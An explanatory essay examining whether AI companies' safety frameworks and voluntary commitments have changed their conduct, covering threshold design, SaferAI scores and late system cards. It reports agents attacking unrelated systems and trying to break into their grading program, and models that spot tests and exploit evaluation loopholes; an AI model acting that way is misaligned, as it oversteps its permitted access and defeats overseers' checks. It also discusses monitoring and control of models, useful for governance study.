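# AI developers' safety frameworks and calls for preparedness: have they changed what companies do?

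## What have AI developers promised, and what would count as a track record?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have warned since 2023 that AI may advance faster than society can respond to it. In that time they have also published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. The first frameworks were voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required at the time. It is hard to tell whether these promises have changed what the companies do, partly because the companies hold much of the evidence internally.

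The warnings grew blunter in 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) that "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly, and that the next few years would probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing part in building its own successors "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has called for urgent action in a "precious window before AGI arrives", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) Part of the worry is that governments act slowly. Amodei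 points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go in that time from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses.

All three men help run the companies whose speed worries them. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voiced similar fears on 30 November 2026, the journalist Frank Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, drily wished for somebody in a position to do something about it. Safety frameworks are the companies' closest thing to a reply, because a framework binds, or is at least said to bind, the company that issues the warning.

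### Misuse, loss of control and automated research

Most of the warnings concern two kinds of harm. One is misuse, in which people use a model to do serious harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The cyberattacks are already happening. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. For biological weapons, nobody had shown that a novice could make one with a model's help, but several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help meaningfully. Companies make many decisions under the frameworks with this kind of uncertainty.

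Loss of control means a model acting against its developer's intentions in ways people cannot reliably stop. The example that most alarmed the industry in 2026 involved a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Amodei, the agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei runs a competitor, but OpenAI's Pachocki concedes the substance of this account, saying that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were out of bounds and against the spirit of their training.

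The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so it is better evidence that agents can depart from their instructions than that people cannot stop them. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same flaw could turn much of the internet's infrastructure into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast depends on the agents' abilities continuing to grow at the pace he describes.

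Automated AI research, in which models improve models, belongs on the list because it would shorten the time available for dealing with everything else, even though it hurts nobody directly. OpenAI says its agents already do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Fortune). The ratio measures quantity of work, and three days of an agent's output may not advance research as far as three days of a scientist's. Even so, it shows why the people who write these essays now mean "faster than society can respond" literally.

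The frameworks cover some of these dangers more than others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It knows the frameworks well but is not a disinterested party, because it first proposed the idea. It found that they most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control by name among the threats they cover. OpenAI and Anthropic addressed these risks mainly through automated research. Misuse may also turn into loss of control, since Pachocki expects an agent that someone has trained for crime to go beyond what its operator wanted.

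### Five promises in ten months

Seven companies made the first joint promise on 21 July 2023 at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's account, lists eight voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) states the general principle that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them. The commitments included security testing before release, sharing information about managing risks, and spending on cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy advocacy group. The trade association CDIA also lists protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief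 could copy and run), developing a way to watermark AI-generated sound and images, and reporting publicly on what each system can and cannot do.

These were mostly promises to do certain kinds of work. They set no level of danger at which a company had to hold a model back, so a company that got worrying test results had made no specific commitment about what to do next.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which are numbered sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. If a model showed abilities that belonged to a higher level, the policy required Anthropic to have that level's safeguards in place before training the model further or releasing it.

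OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which has the same conditional structure. In its April 2025 rewrite, OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches the next threshold, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Safeguards during development matter because a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it.

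Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels". To set them, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need for each. Under the framework, the company should have a plan to reduce the risk when a model nears one of these levels.

Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a framework of this kind by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government first published their agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 21 May, and more companies have signed since. Each framework was to say at what point a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". The agreement went further than any earlier joint promise. In the most extreme circumstances, the UK government announced, the companies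 would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below that point.

Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, another law firm's summary, explains that each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from governments where appropriate. Each company also runs the tests and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks gave conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. All twelve included provisions for their own revision. OpenAI has revised its framework, and Anthropic replaced the RSP with a different design in February 2026.

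Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures were still voluntary at the start of 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. Pachocki now wants the companies' frameworks to become mandatory safety bars, which suggests he does not think promises will be enough.

### Four questions for every case

A published promise is not yet a track record. For that, one needs occasions on which the promise applied and some way of seeing what the company did. Four questions, put to every company in the same form, help to sort the cases:

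1. Did a written rule call for action?
2. Did the company act?
3. Did acting cost it something?
4. Can an outsider confirm it?

A company's compliance should be judged against the version of its framework in force at the time. A company that weakens its framework in March and follows the weaker version in April has complied, though the weakening should be counted against it separately. Companies also take steps that no rule requires. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described the company's recent steps as voluntary and said it hoped to formalize them over time. Such a step may improve safety a great deal, but it is evidence about the judgment of Anthropic's leaders and gives little evidence of whether a framework can keep a company to a commitment its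 leaders would rather abandon.

A company can act without cancelling a release. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious use, sell access only to customers it has vetted, or guard the weights more closely. The extra safeguards on the 2025 models count as action even though those models went on sale.

Cost matters because a rule has not been tested if it only requires what a company already wanted to do. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission, but he is a chief executive describing his own company. To weigh his claim, a reader would want to know which product the company held back on each occasion, for how long, and what its competitors sold in the meantime. Cheap measures can still be useful. A filter that costs almost nothing may block most dangerous requests, even though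 adopting it is little evidence of the company's resolve.

Outsiders can see a model's release date, its terms of access, and its system card, the report a company publishes on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. They usually cannot see models that the company uses only internally, or how it decided that a test result fell just short of a threshold. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Even with such access, an honest company and an honest evaluator may underestimate what a model can do, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

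### Why a delay proves little

Suppose an imaginary developer, Larkspur, plans to release a model on 1 March. In February its testers find that the model gives a novice real help towards making a known pathogen. Larkspur's framework requires safeguards before release, and its engineers need until 12 April to build a filter that blocks such requests. The company truthfully announces that it has held the model back six weeks for safety.

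But the model's coding tool also has a fault, which a second team, working at the same time, needs until 5 April to fix. Without the framework, Larkspur would have released the model on 5 April, so the framework accounts for one week of the six. If the fault had taken eight weeks to fix, the framework would have added no delay, and Larkspur could have made much the same announcement. In general, if safety work would delay a model by *S* weeks and other work done at the same time would delay it by *O* weeks, the framework explains *S* − *O* weeks of the delay, or none if *O* is larger. The public sees the total delay but hardly ever learns *O*, which may include time spent waiting for a late data centre or improving the model after a competitor has launched a better one.

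The eight-week version also shows that weeks of delay are a poor measure of a framework's effect. The framework did not delay Larkspur in that version, but the company released the model with a filter it would otherwise have lacked.

Real announcements have the same problem. At the end of November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first large stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the disclosure, as quoted by Landymore, the delay was "primarily" to gain time to improve security around the model's weights and alignment, which is work on getting the model to behave as intended. That may be accurate, but "primarily" allows for other reasons, and outsiders can't compare the actual schedule with the one Anthropic would have followed without the security concerns.

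A framework can also be useful without ever stopping a release. Suppose Larkspur learns from its bad spring and starts on the filter for its next model months ahead, because it knows the framework will require one. The model comes out on the planned day, and the framework has worked as its designers hoped. Another company might also have never stopped a release, but because it set its thresholds where no model was likely to reach them, or because its tests were too weak to detect when one did. A count of cancelled releases would not distinguish between the two companies.

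No comparison cleanly shows what each company would have done without its framework. Companies that write strict frameworks were probably more cautious to begin with, so comparing them with companies that have none confuses the framework's effect with the effect of that caution. Comparing one company before and after it adopted a framework has a different problem, because its models became more dangerous over the same period and customers or lawyers might have insisted on safeguards anyway. Dated records help somewhat, especially if they show that the rule came before the test result and the safeguard came after it. Cases deserve the most weight when a written rule already required something the company had a commercial reason to avoid, and people outside the company could see what it did.

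## How does a safety framework turn a test result into a decision?

A safety framework is a chain of rules. The company names a risk, describes the level of ability at which the risk becomes serious, tests its model, judges whether the model has reached that level, chooses safeguards and decides whether to release the model. Every step requires judgement, so it is often hard to say whether a written rule called for action.

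OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how a test result becomes a decision, because OpenAI wrote down most of the steps and later applied the cybersecurity part to Astra, the first model it rated Critical. This section discusses the April 2025 version. In May 2026, in a separate document on how its practices fit new laws, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

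### Naming the risk and setting the thresholds

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be severe, some ability of the model must plausibly be able to cause it, and OpenAI must be able to measure that ability. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair.

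In April 2025 three areas met OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, its name for automated AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the criteria. It put nuclear weapons on a list for further research, along with several abilities relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI has set no High or Critical level for anything on that list.

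For each area it tracks, OpenAI works out how the ability could lead to severe harm and then describes two thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary published the same day as the framework, defines High as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical as one that could open unprecedented routes.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for exploitable flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, given tools but no human help, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical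 if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

The High threshold mainly requires OpenAI to protect the model against theft and to have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders. In cybersecurity, but not in the other two areas, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself before using it internally on a large scale. OpenAI's reason is that a model skilled at hacking might get past the monitoring and closed test environments that the company relies on to control every other risk.

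At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. OpenAI would therefore write the conditions for ending its own halt, possibly while it had a valuable model on hold. Even after specifying the safeguards, it would still have to follow the rule on safeguards during development.

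Two careful readers could easily place the same model at different levels under these definitions, because OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many" or what makes a target reasonably hardened. The April text mentions zero-day exploits only under Critical, but a later OpenAI post described High as the ability either to develop working zero-day exploits that can attack well-defended systems remotely, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Under that later description, the two levels differ mainly in how many systems the model can attack and how little human help it needs.

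### Testing the model and reading the result

The framework covers any new release or update with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. It also covers important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides doubtful cases.

Every covered model first goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats a single round of results as a lower bound of the model's abilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. It can add slower "deep dives", such as laboratory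 studies or attacks by human experts, to check that the automated tests measure the right thing.

The results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or recommend a deep dive. OpenAI calls this a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. This approach makes sense because a model may score well after seeing similar problems in training, or badly because the test software broke. But it also means the group does not have to find that a model crossed the threshold, even if the model scored above the mark OpenAI set in advance.

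OpenAI also chooses the tests, and the framework contains no list of cybersecurity tests or pass marks. The number of attempts can also change the result. Suppose that Larkspur, the imaginary developer from earlier, has a model that breaks into a practice network on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, or 5% for one attempt, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. Larkspur could truthfully report either the 5% or the 92%, but the 92% is more relevant to the risk from an attacker who can try 50 times.

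Failures are hard to interpret too. If Larkspur runs 30 attempts and all fail, the model might have no chance of getting in, but a model that succeeds one time in fifty would also fail all 30 more than half the time. Testers can often conclude only that they cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in Astra. OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not list "cannot rule out" among the advisory group's findings. It provides for a deep dive, and for starting on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but it does not specify how small the chance of a Critical ability must be before the company may carry on as usual. A company could therefore act on the suspicion or wait for proof, and in either case say it had followed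 the framework. For the High threshold, at least, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach it.

### Choosing safeguards and deciding on release

Once a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI lists the plausible ways releasing it could lead to severe harm and picks safeguards for each. It also decides how to measure whether each safeguard works and how well it has to work.

For misuse, the company can try to show that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors would catch misuse before it did much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, the company can argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it in time, or that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards for each argument but warns readers not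 to treat them as a checklist.

The advisory group receives all this in a Safeguards Report and judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger safeguards or different terms of release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

OpenAI does not define "sufficiently", and a great deal depends on that word. It puts numbers on severe harm but not on the chance of severe harm it would accept. If one set of safeguards cut the yearly chance from one in ten to one in a hundred, and another cut it to one in ten thousand, both would reduce the risk a great deal, but the text doesn't settle whether the weaker set would be enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April text, concludes that without a stated level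 of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That may be slightly too strong, because a company that has to write down how each safeguard could fail, and how well it must perform, will probably catch some mistakes. But the critique is right that an outsider would struggle to use the word to show that a release broke the rules.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The announcement is the easiest of these conditions for outsiders to check.

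The advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, approves or rejects each recommendation and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Leadership can decide without the group, since OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

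The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's leadership. It can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a release, so the person most responsible for the company's commercial success can accept the remaining risk, and the committee may not review that decision until after the release.

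These rights also depend on having people to do the work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed. OpenAI's framework gives the advisory group a formal role, but it does not specify which staff run the tests and lets leadership decide how much money and time the work gets.

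### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind reach a decision

Anthropic's earlier design tied test results to safeguards more tightly. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of the RSP, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the next capability threshold to remain under its existing ASL. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also had to repeat its full assessment whenever a model's effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a finished model.

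This changed how uncertainty affected the decision. At OpenAI, low scores on the automated tests allow the advisory group to conclude that a model is not High. At Anthropic, an unclear result would have kept the company from making its case, which pointed towards stricter safeguards.

The current RSP, version 3.4 of July 2026, has four thresholds. One covers helping people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers helping well-funded teams make new ones. Of the other two, one covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage with lasting consequences, and one covers automated research. None covers cyberattacks. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

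Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report describes the tests, the safeguards and the risk that remains from each threat, and explains whether the models' benefits justify that risk. Between these reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research.

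Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions on risk, development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if the company's decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk.

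Under this design, a worrying test result mostly obliges Anthropic to explain itself. The company does promise to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, or better ones. It also promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. In the other, all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has yet to match them. In other situations, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

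The threshold for automated research has a numerical definition, but applying it still takes judgement. One way for a model to cross it is for AI progress to run at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. Progress multiplies from year to year, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly growth. If computing power and efficiency together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled rate gives an 81-fold gain. Somebody still has to estimate the normal rate and how much of the speed-up came from AI. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI were speeding up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down enough to leave the overall rate of progress unchanged. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

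Google DeepMind generally sets one threshold for each danger, while OpenAI sets two. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization SaferAI, quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. That version sets the threshold for AI research at "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates, and omits the previous version's example of a doubling. Google DeepMind is more exact than OpenAI about protection against theft. It links its thresholds to security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, and gives reasons for each link, whereas OpenAI lists security practices without saying what level of protection would be enough. But Google DeepMind says less about who decides, referring only to an "appropriate governance function".

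### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting thresholds and deciding how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governance. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. The four groups count equally towards the overall score.

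A framework got 0% on a criterion for not mentioning the matter, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for limited information, 50% for decent information with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for an excellent treatment and 100% for the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the groups, another first scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores. The researchers published their reasons for every score so that readers can disagree with particular ones.

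| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
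| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of all peers | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. At 54%, it would score three times the median. (The paper also gives 28% for the best possible score on analysing risks, where its main table has 39%. The lower figure would bring the overall result down to 51%, which hardly affects the argument.)

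The detailed scores show fairly precisely where companies keep discretion. Most explain how they decide on release, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50% for that, but they say much less about what the decision should be. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and none scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). No company scored above 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short. METR had found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, but it checked only whether conditions existed, while SaferAI also graded how firm they were.

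Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks' vague commitments make it hard for an outsider to predict what a company will decide, assess whether its planned response is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They think the frameworks are currently more useful for companies to learn from than for holding companies to account.

The scores measure what a framework contains, not how safely the company behaves. A company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch anything, or badly because it does careful work that it does not describe. The scores also depend on the criteria. Meta came out one point ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, an assessment that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of the RSP, not the current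 design.

A more basic objection is that the field is young, so criteria from aviation and nuclear power may not fit it. Those industries developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, whereas AI developers are writing rules for abilities that nobody has yet seen. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it calls fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid". Stelling and colleagues accept much of the objection. They call their benchmark aspirational, say that low scores may be natural at this stage, and acknowledge that good risk management for AI may need methods that do not exist yet.

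The best score across all peers only partly answers this objection. It shows that at least one AI company has already written down each of the stronger provisions, but 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five that the researchers count as leading in AI, and a company with less capable models may give up little by promising a great deal. The objection is most convincing for risk analysis, where even a framework that copied every best provision would score only 39%, and nobody has a reliable way to turn a jailbreak rate into a probability of catastrophe. It is much weaker for governance, where such a framework would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's, scored zero on internal audit, which banks have long used and which an AI company could set up without any advance in the science of AI.

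## Have companies kept the promises that outsiders can check?

Some of the companies promised to publish something by a certain date, and outsiders can easily check whether they did. A company may publish its framework on time and then ignore it, so meeting the deadline is weak evidence of safety. But a company that misses the deadline gives people less reason to trust that it would keep a harder promise, such as holding back a product.

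### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple in July 2024.

The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on phrases from the text. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a program for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had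 done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses.

Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, which is low for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%.

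Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, whichever of the paper's two averages is used. The averages are 17% and 22.9%, and they differ only because Palantir scores zero in the text and 100% in the main table.

A company that scored zero on weight security may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish information. A company could have kept the other seven without telling anyone, so a low score on those shows only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence.

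Companies have much less excuse for silence when the promise was to report publicly. All 16 described what their main models could do, which also helps advertise them, but the researchers gave credit for reporting safety evaluations only to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This gap is probably the study's most revealing result. However, the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available (in the September version, more powerful than the company's own best model), and some of the models the researchers scored may not have met that condition.

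High scores can mislead too. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points because they had nothing to watermark. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. The researchers could not tell whether companies acted because of the commitments or would have done the same things anyway.

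Companies' own accounts are not enough to show whether they kept their promises. Salesforce, for instance, said it had met a commitment by rewarding people who report security flaws, but didn't specify whether the rewards covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues criticize the White House for not setting up a way to monitor the commitments, and they recommend that companies publish regular reports on what they did to meet each one. They highlight a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments next to its actions, but note that such a page does not prove that the actions were sufficient.

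### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check because its sixteen original signers had a deadline, 10 February 2025.

| Record | Original signers |
|---|---|
| Had a framework by May 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft in February 2025 and a full framework in August | xAI |
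| Published a related document, but no framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung |
| Published none | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

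METR's March count was more favourable. METR found twelve published frameworks, ten from original signers and two from Magic and Nvidia, which signed later. It counted any published framework, including xAI's draft, while the Midas Project asked whether a company had done everything it promised. Meta therefore appeared on METR's list and also among the Midas Project's ten failures.

The count then stopped rising. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had the same twelve frameworks in December 2025. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to evidence the Future of Life Institute collected for an index of AI companies' safety practices.

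Ten of the original sixteen companies eventually published a framework, nine of them on time or at most a few weeks late. Three of those nine published before the deadline could have influenced them, so the Seoul promise can explain at most seven of the ten frameworks. Seven new frameworks in under two years is still a real effect for a promise without penalties. It is weaker evidence of safety, because several of the seven are among the lowest in SaferAI's scores.

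### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that the company called it its most capable model yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer pointed out that Google had promised the White House it would publish reports on significant new models within the scope of the commitments. In Seoul, Google had also promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. These promises almost certainly covered a model that Google itself advertised as ahead of the industry.

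Google's explanation was that the release was "experimental". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But according to TIME, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier.

Google published the model card 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. It published the details of its tests for dangerous abilities on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The tests showed "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level.

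In an open letter published that August by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release. In the spring, Google had told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

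The White House wording set no date for a report, so Google can argue, narrowly, that it kept its promise by publishing one. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether and how to use a model, and by late April the public had been using this model for a month. If Google had finished its tests before the release, as Doshi said, publishing the results at the same time would have taken very little extra effort.

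OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get one (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

OpenAI's argument fits the White House text fairly well, because the commitments applied only to models more capable than the existing best. It is less convincing as a reason for leaving users without safety results, because a less capable model can still be easier to trick. When OpenAI later brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that the model had scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, lower than o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It did far better on jailbreak prompts written by people, scoring 0.96. OpenAI also partly met the criticism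 by announcing a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it would publish its test results more often.

OpenAI had less excuse for its delay in reporting on the safety of Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025. The company said it had tested the tool rigorously, but it published the safety report 22 days after the release, according to TIME. The public waited just as long for Google's first model card.

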